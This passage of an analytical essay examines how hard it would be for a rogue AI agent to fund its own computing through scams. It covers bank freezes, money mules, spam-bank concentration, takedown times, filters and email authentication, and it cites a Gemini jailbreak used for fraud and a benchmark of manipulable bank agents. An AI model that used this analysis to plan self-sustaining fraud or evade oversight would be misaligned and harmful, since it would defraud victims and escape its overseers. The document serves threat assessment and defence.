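A much smaller case is closer to what an agent might do. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking man who posed as a patriotic American veteran on the messaging service Telegram, where his channel had about 17,000 subscribers. From September 2025, he used AI to write posts, set up servers, fix code and help steal passwords. Google's Gemini did most of this work, after he used prompts to get around its safeguards. He paid almost nothing for it because he used 73 access keys that were probably stolen.

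The man still chose the targets and the schemes, and he corrected the AI's mistakes. The first time he left it to post by itself, it posted every 20 minutes all night and used Russian slang in the veteran's messages. Gemini fixed the problem after he complained, but an agent working alone would have had to notice it without him.

The operation took over more than 29 website administrator accounts and got into at least one company's systems, but it is not known to have made much money. It emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet, though Trend Micro does not say how much the wallet held. The man behind the operation also tried to sell a new digital token, but the attempt ended before it earned a meaningful return, and a chatbot meant to attract more followers was not working when the researchers found it. Trend Micro concluded that AI did not guarantee large-scale success, which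 is fairly credible because the company sells protection against this kind of crime and has no obvious reason to play it down. The man had also run his channel for more than four years before he used AI, so he had an existing audience that a newly independent agent would lack.

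## Collecting the money, and how fast banks stop it

An agent that persuades someone to pay still needs an account to receive the money. Opening one normally requires a real person's identity, and the account becomes useless once a bank connects it to fraud. An agent could therefore persuade more people to pay than it can collect from. Research on spam, stolen passwords and frozen transfers gives some idea of how tight this limit is.

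### Three banks behind 95% of the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. Several of them had also measured the Storm botnet. They gathered nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and picked out websites selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Most of these shops belonged to affiliate programmes, which take the payments, ship the goods and pay spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

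The researchers then placed more than 100 orders. A card payment travels from the customer's bank to the seller's bank through a network such as Visa, so the bank that issued their cards could help them identify the seller's bank. They identified it for 76 purchases, which went to only 13 banks. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised each shop.

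The sellers could replace their web addresses more easily than their banks. They also depended on a few companies for addresses, and a single Russian firm had registered almost 40% of them, but a new address cost less than a dollar and thousands of companies could host the website. Opening a merchant account, which lets a business take card payments, took days or weeks directly with a bank, and at least five days even through middlemen who catered to risky businesses. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months and saw the sellers use only one new bank.

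The 95% figure is partly extrapolated. The researchers did not buy from every website, so they assumed that all the shops in a programme used the same bank. Their purchases supported this assumption with only two exceptions.

One proposal is for US banks to refuse certain card payments to a short list of foreign banks. Defenders could update the list by making a few test purchases, faster than sellers could find new banks.

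### What happened when the accounts closed

Brand owners and card networks soon tried something similar. A brand owner would buy something from a shop to find out which bank it used, then complain to the card network, which could fine the bank or stop it from serving merchants. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes over two years that included this campaign, and combined records of about 170 complaints with 429 successful orders of their own.

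In all but a few cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. The test purchase cost a few tens of dollars. The seller lost sales while it looked for a new bank, and often lost its holdback, the revenue that the bank keeps as security. Banks typically hold back 10% for three to six months, and McCoy and colleagues estimate that sellers could forfeit over $1 million this way.

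Accounts also disappeared without a complaint, for instance because too many customers had disputed their charges. This is what happened the next time the researchers ordered from the same programme:

| Next order | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Went through at the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through at a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

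Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but on average they did little to stop them from selling. The results differed between the two trades. Among software sellers, 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints were followed by no further successful order, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. Among pharmacies, the same was true of 4 of the 32 accounts that drew complaints and 26 of the 141 that did not, so complaints seem to have made no difference. These numbers are small, and some of the sellers may have resumed later.

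Persistence probably explains the software result. One large software maker complained about each new account opened by every programme that sold pirated copies. In November 2011, a programme called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and it was closing while it looked for another. "All OEM affiliate programs have closed," a member of an underground forum wrote soon afterwards. But two programmes kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about it.

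Action against pharmacies was less consistent, and the pharmacies had more money to fight it. One programme lost its accounts at two banks, opened new ones at the same banks, lost those too, and then opened two more in China.

Some pharmacies defended themselves by screening out test purchases, and lost real customers as a result. One began asking new customers for photo identification, and a spammer who worked for it complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through. Pressure on payment accounts can therefore lower the conversion rate too.

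The researchers ordered from each programme only about once a month, so they could not measure exactly how long sellers went without an account, but they thought a replacement could take weeks. If, for example, an account lasts 30 days and replacing it takes 14, the seller can take payments 68% of the time.

An agent that took card payments for goods it never sent would probably do worse. Most of the sellers in these studies shipped real products, partly because customers who receive nothing dispute the charge, and a seller with too many disputes loses its account. If the account lasted only five days and replacing it still took 14, the agent could take payments 26% of the time, however persuasive it was.

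### Why stolen bank passwords are cheap

Fraudsters who steal bank passwords face a similar shortage. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley start from Regulation E, a US rule that limits a customer's loss from an unauthorized electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly. Most banks refund the whole amount.

This protection would ruin banks if customers could easily make transfers that were both untraceable and irreversible, because anyone could send their savings to a hidden account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks offer refunds and stay in business, so Florêncio and Herley conclude that such transfers must be hard to make.

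A thief with a password therefore needs a mule. The mule receives a transfer that the bank can reverse and passes the money on in a form that it can't. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief takes $9,000 and the mule keeps a 10% commission:

| | Before the victim notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

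The mule, who may have thought the job was real, ends up with the loss. If the mule can't repay the money, a bank has to cover it.

Passwords are much easier to steal than mules are to recruit. One botnet collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. Florêncio and Herley cite the journalist Brian Krebs, who interviewed over 150 mules and found that most handled only one transfer. At that rate, the thieves would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use all the passwords. The network equipment maker Cisco estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every one the available mules could handle.

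A shortage of money mules would explain why stolen logins are so cheap. Sellers typically ask for no more than 5% of the money in the account, which makes sense only if getting the money out is the hard part. But the prices are weak evidence, because researchers saw only offers, not completed sales.

In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2016), Florêncio and Herley conclude that a small reduction in password theft would not reduce fraud, because thieves already have more passwords than they can use. Banks would do better to catch mule accounts.

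*On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports that Krebs disagreed about who loses the money, pointing out that the main victims are small and medium-sized businesses, which have to bear such losses themselves. His correction is fair, but thieves who steal from businesses still need mules.

The theory applies less well to authorised payment fraud. Regulation E generally does not cover payments that customers make themselves, even if someone tricked them into paying. The fraudster still needs a mule account, but the bank has less reason to reverse the transfer, so the account may last longer and collect from several victims.

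Krebs estimated that each mule was worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang. Under the assumptions used so far, an agent with its own eight-chip machine has to spend $930 a day on computing, so it would need a new mule about every eleven days. To run a thousand-chip research cluster, it would need about twelve a day. The agent can hold more conversations by renting more computing power, but it still has to find and persuade each mule, and any of them might keep the money, go to the police or be exposed by a decoy victim.

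### How much of a bank transfer gets frozen

The kept fraction (k) depends largely on whether banks can freeze a payment before the money moves on. An FBI team asks them to do this. In 2025, it handled 3,900 cases in which fraudsters tried to take a total of $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million (58%), according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). For transfers within the United States, the rate was 61%, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. The two sets of figures imply a rate of 52% for transfers abroad.

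One report can also protect later victims. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fraudster's account, and the FBI's team had the account frozen. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and alerted the sender's bank, which recalled the money.

But the 58% rate applies to an unusual group of victims. The team took on fewer than 1 in 250 of the complaints the FBI received, and the average attempted theft in those cases was nearly $300,000. The $679 million frozen is only about 3% of the losses reported for the year. Tom's Hardware reports that $11.4 billion of those losses involved cryptocurrency. If all the frozen money came from the remaining losses, banks froze about 7% of those at the FBI's request. Banks also recall payments without the FBI's help, so the true share they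 stop is higher.

Victims in Singapore reported losing S$913.1 million to scams of all sizes in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. The police recovered S$140.5 million, or 15%, including S$22.8 million in cryptocurrency, according to the force's *Infographic for ASCB 2025*. The police count money as recovered when they have frozen it in the accounts of scammers or mules, so victims may not have it back yet, according to the force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*.

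Cryptocurrency accounted for S$182.2 million of the losses, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). Singapore's police therefore froze about 13% of the cryptocurrency and 16% of the other money lost. The difference is surprisingly small, given that no bank can recall a cryptocurrency payment.

### Cryptocurrency and the $17 billion seizure figure

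Some cryptocurrencies are issued by a company that can freeze them. Most of the cryptocurrency that Singapore's scam victims lost in the first half of 2025 was Tether, Bitcoin or Ethereum, according to Fintech News Singapore. Tether is a stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount, in this case one dollar. The issuer can block an address so that the holder can't move the tokens in it. Nobody has that power over Bitcoin, so the police have to get the owner's keys or intercept the money at an exchange.

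US authorities helped freeze more than $1 billion in stolen cryptocurrency between March and November 2026 (Stone, 2026, *DOJ Scam Crackdown Reaches 800 Defendants and Freezes $1 Billion in Crypto*). That is about 12% of the roughly $8.2 billion in cryptocurrency losses Americans would have reported over the same period at the 2025 rate. This is close to Singapore's figure, but the comparison is rough because some of the frozen money may have come from earlier years or from victims in other countries.

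Freezes often come in large batches. In September 2026, a US task force restrained $52 million in one day, according to the Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026). The task force also acted against Xinbi Guarantee, a marketplace that many scammers use. Closing such a marketplace could disrupt all of them at once, much as closing an account at one of the three spam banks affected several programmes.

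FBI director Kash Patel gave a much larger figure, saying that an operation against scam centres had seized nearly $17 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest-Ever Crackdown on Scammers* (2026). That equals about 81% of all the losses Americans reported to the FBI for 2025, but it does not mean that fraudsters now keep only 19% of what they take.

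The $17 billion may well include one very large case. In October 2025, US prosecutors asked a court for about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion, which they linked to the head of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. That much bitcoin would have taken years to accumulate, and its price had risen a great deal over that time.

Seizures like this mostly threaten savings. A criminal group that keeps its profits can lose many years' worth in a day, while an agent that spends its income on computing within a week has little to seize. The agent would be more exposed if it were saving for something expensive, such as a research cluster.

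### A range for the kept fraction

| Payments | Frozen | Not frozen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transfers that the FBI's team pursued, 2025 | 58% | 42% |
| Singapore, all except cryptocurrency, 2025 | 16% | 84% |
| Singapore, cryptocurrency, 2025 | 13% | 87% |
| United States, cryptocurrency, March to November 2026 | about 12% | about 88% |

A fraudster also has to pay a mule for the receiving account. If the mule takes a 10% commission, the fraudster keeps about 76% of the money from ordinary transfers in Singapore and 38% from large transfers that the FBI's team pursues. The earlier examples assumed 50%, so an agent with its own machine had to take $1,860 a day from victims. It would need to take about $1,220 a day at 76%, or about $2,450 at 38%.

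Scammers could keep a larger fraction of the money from small scams. These percentages apply only to losses that victims report, and the police can't freeze a payment they never hear about. Someone who loses $35 on a fake delivery fee is less likely to report it than someone who loses the deposit on a house. An AI agent could also keep a smaller fraction than these percentages suggest, because a money mule may steal from it and it would struggle to recover the money in court.

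In 2012, businesses that banks considered risky often paid 10% or more of their card sales in fees and had another 10% held back, which left them about $80 from each $100. A seller who disappeared before customers disputed their charges could keep the $80, and the bank had to refund the customers. Banks therefore have a strong reason to check new merchants and to delay paying the ones they do not trust.

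None of these percentages includes payments that were prevented. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million. Such warnings lower the average payment per victim (v) by cutting off the later payments that make a long con worthwhile.

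### When governments make banks responsible

Freezes recover money one case at a time. Governments can also make banks cover fraud losses or require them to do more to prevent fraud. This takes longer but affects every fraudster who uses those banks.

| Change | Proposed | In force | Losses before | Losses after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK: payee-name checks | November 2018 | mid-2020 | £456 million (2019) | £583 million (2021) |
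| UK: mandatory reimbursement | September 2022 | October 2024 | £460 million (2023) | £258 million (first half of 2025) |
| Singapore: Shared Responsibility Framework | October 2023 | December 2024 | S$1,112 million (2024) | S$913 million (2025) |
| Singapore: Protection from Scams Act | August 2024 | July 2025 | S$500 million (first half of 2025) | S$411 million (first half of 2026) |

The UK figures are for authorised payment fraud and come from UK Finance, a trade body for banks. A payee-name check compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if the two differ. Losses rose after the six largest banking groups introduced these checks, but the pandemic moved more activity online at the same time, so the checks may still have helped.

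Under mandatory reimbursement, UK banks have to refund most people who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the receiving bank split the cost. The receiving bank therefore has a reason to look for mule accounts, which it didn't have when the loss fell on another bank's customer. But a refund takes nothing from the fraudster, so the rule reduces a fraudster's income only if it makes banks better at stopping payments.

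The reimbursement rule's results so far are unimpressive. The number of cases fell by 20% in 2024, but mostly before the rule took effect. In the first half of 2025, losses were 12% higher than a year earlier. The rule also leaves out payments abroad, card payments and cryptocurrency, so fraudsters have an incentive to use those instead. UK losses from online card fraud rose by 11% in 2024, to about £400 million. Some of that increase may be fraud that moved from bank transfers, but the increase began too early for the rule to be the main cause.

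Singapore's seemingly more impressive fall in losses has a similar problem. Four cases accounted for S$237.9 million of the losses in 2024, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). Without them, the 2024 total would have been S$874.5 million, less than Singapore lost in 2025. The drop in the number of cases, from 51,501 to 37,308, is better evidence of progress, but the median loss rose from S$1,389 to S$1,644, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026).

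The Shared Responsibility Framework probably had little to do with this. It makes banks and phone companies pay for some phishing losses if they neglected their duties, but it does not cover people who authorise the payment themselves. Singapore passed the Protection from Scams Act for those victims. The Act lets police restrict a person's transfers if they have reason to believe the money is going to a scammer, which gives them more time to convince the victim that it is a scam (Asia News Network, *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024*). It took effect on July 1, 2025 (scam.sg, *Mid-Year Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2025*). Three months later, Singapore also began to restrict scam mules' access to banking and other services.

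Losses in the first half of 2026 were 18% lower than a year earlier, and the median loss also fell. The true drop may be smaller, because late reports tend to raise the total. The police now put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$500 million, but the cryptocurrency share reported by Fintech News Singapore implies that the first published total was about S$455 million. If the 2026 figure grows by the same proportion, the drop will be about 10%.

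Some fraud in Singapore also seems to have moved to other forms of payment. In 2025, the police noticed impersonators pressing victims to withdraw cash, buy gold bars or hand over valuables in person. Cryptocurrency accounted for about 18% of losses in the first half of 2025 and, by subtraction, about 22% in the second half, after the police got their new power. The late reports make that comparison uncertain too. An AI could receive cryptocurrency from anywhere, but it would need a human accomplice to collect gold bars or other valuables in person.

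Australia's reported scam losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024, before parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. The government had proposed mandatory duties for banks, phone companies and online platforms in November 2023. Under the law, the main duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it. Expecting a law may have encouraged companies to act early, but so may the national anti-scam centre that opened in 2023.

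The United States has no general equivalent of the UK rule for the authorised payments that Regulation E does not cover. In 2023, banks that use the payment service Zelle began refunding some victims of impostors. A bill introduced in Congress in 2024 would have gone further, but it did not pass. An executive order of March 2026 focused on pursuing the criminals. Reported losses rose by 26% in 2025.

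These changes took between 11 months and about two years to go from proposal to taking effect. A new law would therefore come too late to stop an agent that needs only a few profitable weeks. It could affect an agent that grows slowly, or the many agents that might copy a successful one. Rules already in force apply to a new fraudster from the first day.

### When the bank's own agent is the weak point

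Banks' defences could also weaken if they let AI agents handle customer service. In *FraudBench* (2026), Pai and Xian test how such agents cope with dishonest callers. They built a fictional bank with 125 customers and gave the agent tools to verify callers, unfreeze cards, change contact details and move money. The agent could also consult 698 internal policy documents. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played the caller in 107 attempted frauds.

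| Bank agent | All attacks handled safely | Money-mule attacks handled safely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.5% | 1 of 9 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 57.9% | 2 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.3% | 1 of 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.5% | 1 of 9 |

Money-mule attacks, in which the caller tried to move other people's money through an account or get around the controls on it, were the hardest type for every model to handle. When a customer who had fallen for a scam asked to make a payment, the agents handled only 14 of 36 attempts safely. These two types of attack are the most relevant to an AI that funds itself through authorised payment fraud, because it needs the victim's payment to go through and the receiving account to stay open.

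Some attacks worked because the bank's agent did not connect a request with what the caller had said earlier. In one type of scenario, the caller admits that the money belongs to somebody else, then asks for a transfer that would otherwise be routine. The two weaker models handled only 4 of 17 such multi-step attacks safely, and the two stronger ones handled 8 and 9.

The test also made the job easier than it would be in practice by giving the agents the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the right documents itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51%.

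An agent could be rated unsafe even if the caller got no money, for example if it refused a transfer but missed the warning signs. In many scenarios, it also had to record what it did or give the right reason when it passed the case to a human. But the automated judge may have missed some thefts, because it read only the conversation and did not check the accounts.

Each model attempted each task only once, and none of the four was among the most capable models of late 2026. Pai and Xian also left out honest customers, so the scores don't measure how many legitimate requests a safer agent would refuse. Real banks normally have other checks behind the help desk, such as software that flags unusual transfers. But if a bank relied on an agent like these to decide whether to lift a freeze, a fraudster's account might stay open longer, and an AI caller could keep calling back until one attempt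 worked.

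## How fast filters, takedowns and account bans respond

Banks usually act late in a scam, once the victim is ready to pay. Email providers, web hosts and phone companies can act earlier by stopping a message or removing a website. They have fought spam and phishing for more than two decades, and researchers have timed some of their countermeasures. These measurements give rough values for closure time (T), both for a single channel and for a whole method.

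### The first day

Blocklists are among the fastest defences. They are shared lists of computers or web addresses that mail servers and browsers block. In the Storm campaign, new listings typically took less than 90 minutes. Removing a website usually takes longer, because someone has to persuade its hosting company to take it down.

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, timed the removal of phishing sites over eight weeks. They took reports from PhishTank, a public site where volunteers report and check phishing pages, and tested each page twice an hour until it disappeared. Excluding those run by one large gang, 1,695 sites still worked at the first test. Half of these were gone within 20 hours of the report, but the average was 62 hours because a few lasted much longer, one for over seventeen weeks. Many other sites had disappeared before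 the first test, so the typical lifetime after a report was shorter than these figures suggest.

Moore and Clayton estimated the number of victims from visitor statistics that some sites had left public. A site removed within a day of being reported would collect real details from about 18 people, and each further day would add about eight. A site with the average lifetime would therefore have about 30 victims, and removing every site after one day would have spared only about 12 of them. The estimate is rough because it relies on daily figures from twenty sites and a sample of 414 responses, about half of them obviously fake.

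How long a site lasts also depends on whether anyone wants it removed. Banks often hire companies to take down sites that imitate them, but those companies did not share what they knew with each other. Sites lasted about five days longer when the bank's own company did not know about them, according to research reported by CircleID (2008). Sites that imitate nobody may last longer. Moore and Clayton tracked 15 web addresses, mainly used to recruit money mules, that lasted 463 hours on average, compared with 196 hours for phishing addresses on the same network of machines. The medians were much closer, at 135 and 111 hours, so a few neglected sites account for most of the difference.

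The large gang shows why closing individual sites may not stop a fraud. It was behind about half of all the reports to PhishTank. Its web addresses lasted 95 hours on average, but it replaced the machines it lost almost at once. Its sites failed completely only once during the eight-week study, and the operation was still running when the study ended.

### Most victims come before detection

Browsers now warn people about known phishing pages, so a site can lose most of its victims while it is still online. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how quickly this happens. The researchers worked with a large financial company that phishers often imitated. Many fake pages loaded images from the company's real website or sent victims there afterwards, so the researchers could use the company's records to see who had visited a fake page and when, and then check which of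 those customers later suffered fraud.

The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Defenders detected it about nine hours in, by which time it had already drawn about 63% of its victims. Browser warnings then cut attacks' effectiveness by more than half by the end of the second hour after detection, and kept it below 10% of its original level after the seventh. But even a warning issued at the moment of detection could have protected only the remaining 37%. Detecting attacks sooner would help more than spreading warnings faster.

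Some attacks were far more successful than average. The largest 10% accounted for 89% of victims, and some stayed online for as long as nine months. A self-funding agent might lose money on most attempts and still survive because of one such attack, though it would have to pay for the failures first.

The method covered only about 39% of the known phishing hosts that targeted the company, and these may not be typical. Most phishing sites do not load material from the brand they imitate (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025). Those sites may be harder to detect, which would make the true delay longer.

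With password phishing, defenders can also prevent losses after a victim visits the phishing page. The first fraudulent transaction came 5.2 days after the visit on average, so a company that knew who had visited could secure the account in time. Authorised payment fraud may leave no such gap.

The invented agent at the start needed seven and a half days to recover the cost of opening a channel. If its channels closed as fast as phishing attacks do, it would run out of money unless new ones were very cheap. But a scammer who talks to people privately is less exposed than a public website, because defenders can't find the conversations by scanning the web. They may have to wait for the victim to report the scam, and victims of romance fraud can take weeks to realise what has happened.

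### Four months after McColo

Defenders have sometimes removed a large part of an industry at once. McColo, a Californian server rental company, had customers who controlled some of the world's largest botnets. These botnets sent more than 75% of all spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Complaints about McColo had little effect until the Washington Post investigated and showed its evidence to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both cut it off on 11 November 2008, according to Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009). Six major botnets lost contact with the computers they controlled.

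Google (2009) reported that spam fell by 70%, and Spamhaus, which runs widely used blocklists, estimated a drop of about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the low figures came from counting spam only after blocklists had stopped much of it.

Clayton's data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers support this explanation. Before the shutdown, the provider rejected up to 900,000 messages on some days because the addresses did not exist, compared with about 50,000 a day afterwards. Spam that got past these simple checks fell by less. Much of what disappeared was therefore crude spam that customers would never have seen, so the spammers' income probably fell by less than 60–70%.

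Spam began to rise again after two weeks. Google reported that by January 2009 it was up 156% from its low point, which would put it at roughly three-quarters of its old level, and that it had recovered completely by the second half of March (*Spam data and trends*, 2009). If the recovery was steady, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of normal spam.

Later shutdowns achieved less. Spam dropped by 30% when another host, 3FN, went offline in June 2009, according to CircleID (2009). It recovered in less than a month, and in only two days after a third host, Real Host, was closed, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Security companies and governments then disrupted several large botnets, including one that had infected more than 250,000 computers, but spam in early 2010 was only 12% lower than in the previous quarter and 6% higher than a year before.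 Google concluded that spammers who lost one botnet bought, rented or built another.

Google also suspected that after the web host McColo was shut down, spammers reorganised so that losing any one host would hurt them less. If so, the shutdown worked so well partly because nobody had tried it before. An AI that studied this history would know not to depend on one host, though it might not be able to afford several.

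These are also figures for spam as a whole. Total volume can recover in four months even if many of the original spammers gave up and others replaced them. An agent that loses its only machine stops running, so it has no chance to recover. Takedowns could therefore eliminate many individual agents and still leave the total amount of AI-run fraud almost unchanged.

### Filters that learn

The most lasting improvements took years. Early spam filters used handwritten rules, such as blocking messages that contained certain phrases. A learned filter derives its rules from examples of spam and legitimate mail.

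The simplest kind, a naive Bayes filter, counts how often each word appears in spam and legitimate mail. Suppose "prize" appears in 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, so it is 20 times as common in spam, and "urgent" is three times as common in spam. If half of all mail is spam, the odds that a new message is spam start at 1 to 1. Finding both words multiplies the odds by 20 and then by 3, giving 60 to 1, or a 98% chance that the message is spam. The filter is "naive" because it treats the words as independent, although "urgent" and "prize" may well appear together.

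Modern filters use neural networks and far more information than single words, but they learn in the same general way. When people mark messages as spam, the provider can use those messages to retrain the filter without anyone having to understand the new scam.

Identical copies of a scam message are especially easy to catch because a provider can pool reports from all its users. Suppose a scammer sends one message to a million people, one reader in a thousand reports it, and the provider blocks it after 20 reports. The message reaches only about 20,000 of the million. If everyone receives a different message, no single text collects 20 reports. The filter then has to judge each message by its similarity to other messages, or count reports against something the messages share, such as the sender.

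### Proving who sent the message

Email originally had no check on the sender's address, so anyone could claim to write from a bank. Engineers later added three. SPF lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature. DMARC checks that at least one of the two matches the address the reader sees, and lets the owner ask other providers to reject mail that fails.

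Email authentication spread slowly because it was voluntary. SPF dates from the early 2000s and DMARC from 2012, but Google and Yahoo did not announce until October 2023 that they would require bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google's rules took effect in February 2024 for anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must also make it easy to unsubscribe and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%.

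Google later reported that Gmail users had received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. That is a large effect for a rule that took four months to introduce, but fraud may not have fallen as much, because authentication only proves which domain a message came from, and a fraudster can own a domain. The rule mostly stops strangers from sending messages that appear to come from a bank's domain, and makes it easier to filter messages from domains with a bad record.

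The limit on spam reports may matter more to an agent that depends on volume. The limit is 0.3%, or three complaints per thousand recipients. In the earlier examples, an agent made one sale per thousand contacts, so to stay within the limit it could draw at most about three complaints for each person it defrauded.

Phone companies have a similar system, with weaker results. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the company where a call starts attaches a signature that shows how sure the company is that the caller has the right to use the number. The US Congress passed a law in December 2019 requiring this, and large phone companies had until the end of June 2021 to comply. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received 50.5 billion automated calls in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024.

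Older parts of the phone network can't carry the signature, so many calls arrive without one, and even a valid signature doesn't show whether the caller is honest. However, complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. YouMail's totals include wanted calls, such as pharmacy reminders, so fraudulent calls may have fallen while the total did not. Complaints may also have fallen because people stopped answering or complaining, and the authorities were taking other action against illegal callers at the same time.

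### Filters against AI-written mail

Language models could remove the advantage that filters get from identical copies, because they can write a different message for every recipient at almost no cost. Criminals already use them widely. AI generated over 51% of the spam in a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks, according to *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025). The study included only emails that Barracuda had detected, so AI writing had not been enough to get these through, but the study didn't measure how many others did get through.

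Direct comparisons of filters are more worrying. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an experiment in which filters became much less accurate after a language model reworded the emails. The filters included Gmail's, Proofpoint's, and the free SpamAssassin, which many mail servers use.

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test of ten detectors, five from academic research and five from industry. It scored each on a scale where 1 is perfect sorting and 0 is no better than chance. Nine of the ten did worse on AI-written mail than on human-written mail. SecureNet, the best detector for human-written mail, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31. One industrial detector improved, from 0.22 to 0.27, but it did poorly on both kinds of mail.

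AI authorship may not explain the whole difference, because the two kinds of mail came from different collections, which could have differed in subject or difficulty. The researchers also tested the detectors as released, without retraining them on the new material. A large email provider retrains its filters continually, so the result better reflects how a new kind of attack would do in its first days than in the long run. An agent's budget depends on how long a provider would take to catch up, which these tests do not measure.

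Part of the problem for filters is that AI-written phishing resembles ordinary mail. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that AI-written phishing emails were closer in meaning to legitimate ones than older, human-written phishing was. Chen and colleagues found that in human-written mail, persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority were more common in phishing than in legitimate messages. AI made both kinds more persuasive, but in most cases it changed the legitimate ones more, so the difference largely disappeared. As more businesses let AI write their emails, a persuasive tone will become less useful for detecting phishing.

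Defenders can improve their text filters. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that a filter that cleaned up the text before analysing it was effective against AI-written phishing. But the study used only 88 AI-written emails, which the researchers picked from about 300 because the models' safeguards made many of the others unconvincing. A criminal's emails might be harder to detect.

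Filters can also use language models. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* cites several studies in which general-purpose models matched or beat smaller models trained specially for the task. These models can identify the request in a message, however it is worded. But they are expensive to run on everybody's mail, as a provider would have to, while a scammer pays only for the messages it writes. Google's business email service alone handled more than 3 billion connections a day in 2010. At a hundredth of a cent per message, having a model read 3 billion messages a day would cost $300,000 a day. A provider would probably use cheaper checks first and save the model for doubtful cases.

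### What remains when the text looks normal

Many of those checks that need less computation don't examine the text, so better writing doesn't help spam get past them. Clayton's provider rejected between 32% and 56% of spam before it reached the content filter, based on where it came from, where it was going or how the sending computer behaved.

A fraudulent message also has to ask for something. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to classify 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. The emails' requests varied much less than their themes. No theme accounted for more than 21.3% of the emails, but 73% asked the reader to follow a link. A filter can check how old the linked site is, who runs it and whether anyone has reported it, even if the email's wording is new.

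Some kinds of fraud are relying less on links. In an older collection of emails, 6.7% of fake invoices in 2015 asked the reader to make contact by phone or other offline means. By 2025, the share was 46.9%. An email provider can block emails containing a phone number that people have reported, but it can't inspect the calls people make. Those calls move the fraud onto the phone network, where authentication has worked less well. Fraud by phone used to require staff to answer the calls, a cost that a voice agent could reduce.

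Account age and sending volume are probably the hardest signals for a new agent to overcome. A new account lacks the years of ordinary mail that an established business has, including replies from people who wanted to hear from it, so a provider can limit how much the account sends and watch how recipients react. The account may have to keep its volume low to avoid attention, which limits the number of contacts (n) even if the provider never identifies a message as fraudulent.

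Bottleneck Labs' seven agents averaged 133 emails a day each. If every thousand emails produced one $200 payment, as in the first invented example, 133 emails a day would bring in about $27 a day before freezes and fees. An agent with its own machine needs $1,860. It could open more accounts, but those would also be new, and a provider might link them by their shared payment details, recovery phone number or pattern of use.

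Sender reputation protects people less if a fraudster takes over an established account, because the message comes from a sender with a good history. It also does little against scams on marketplaces and dating sites, where people expect to hear from strangers.

### Bans by AI companies

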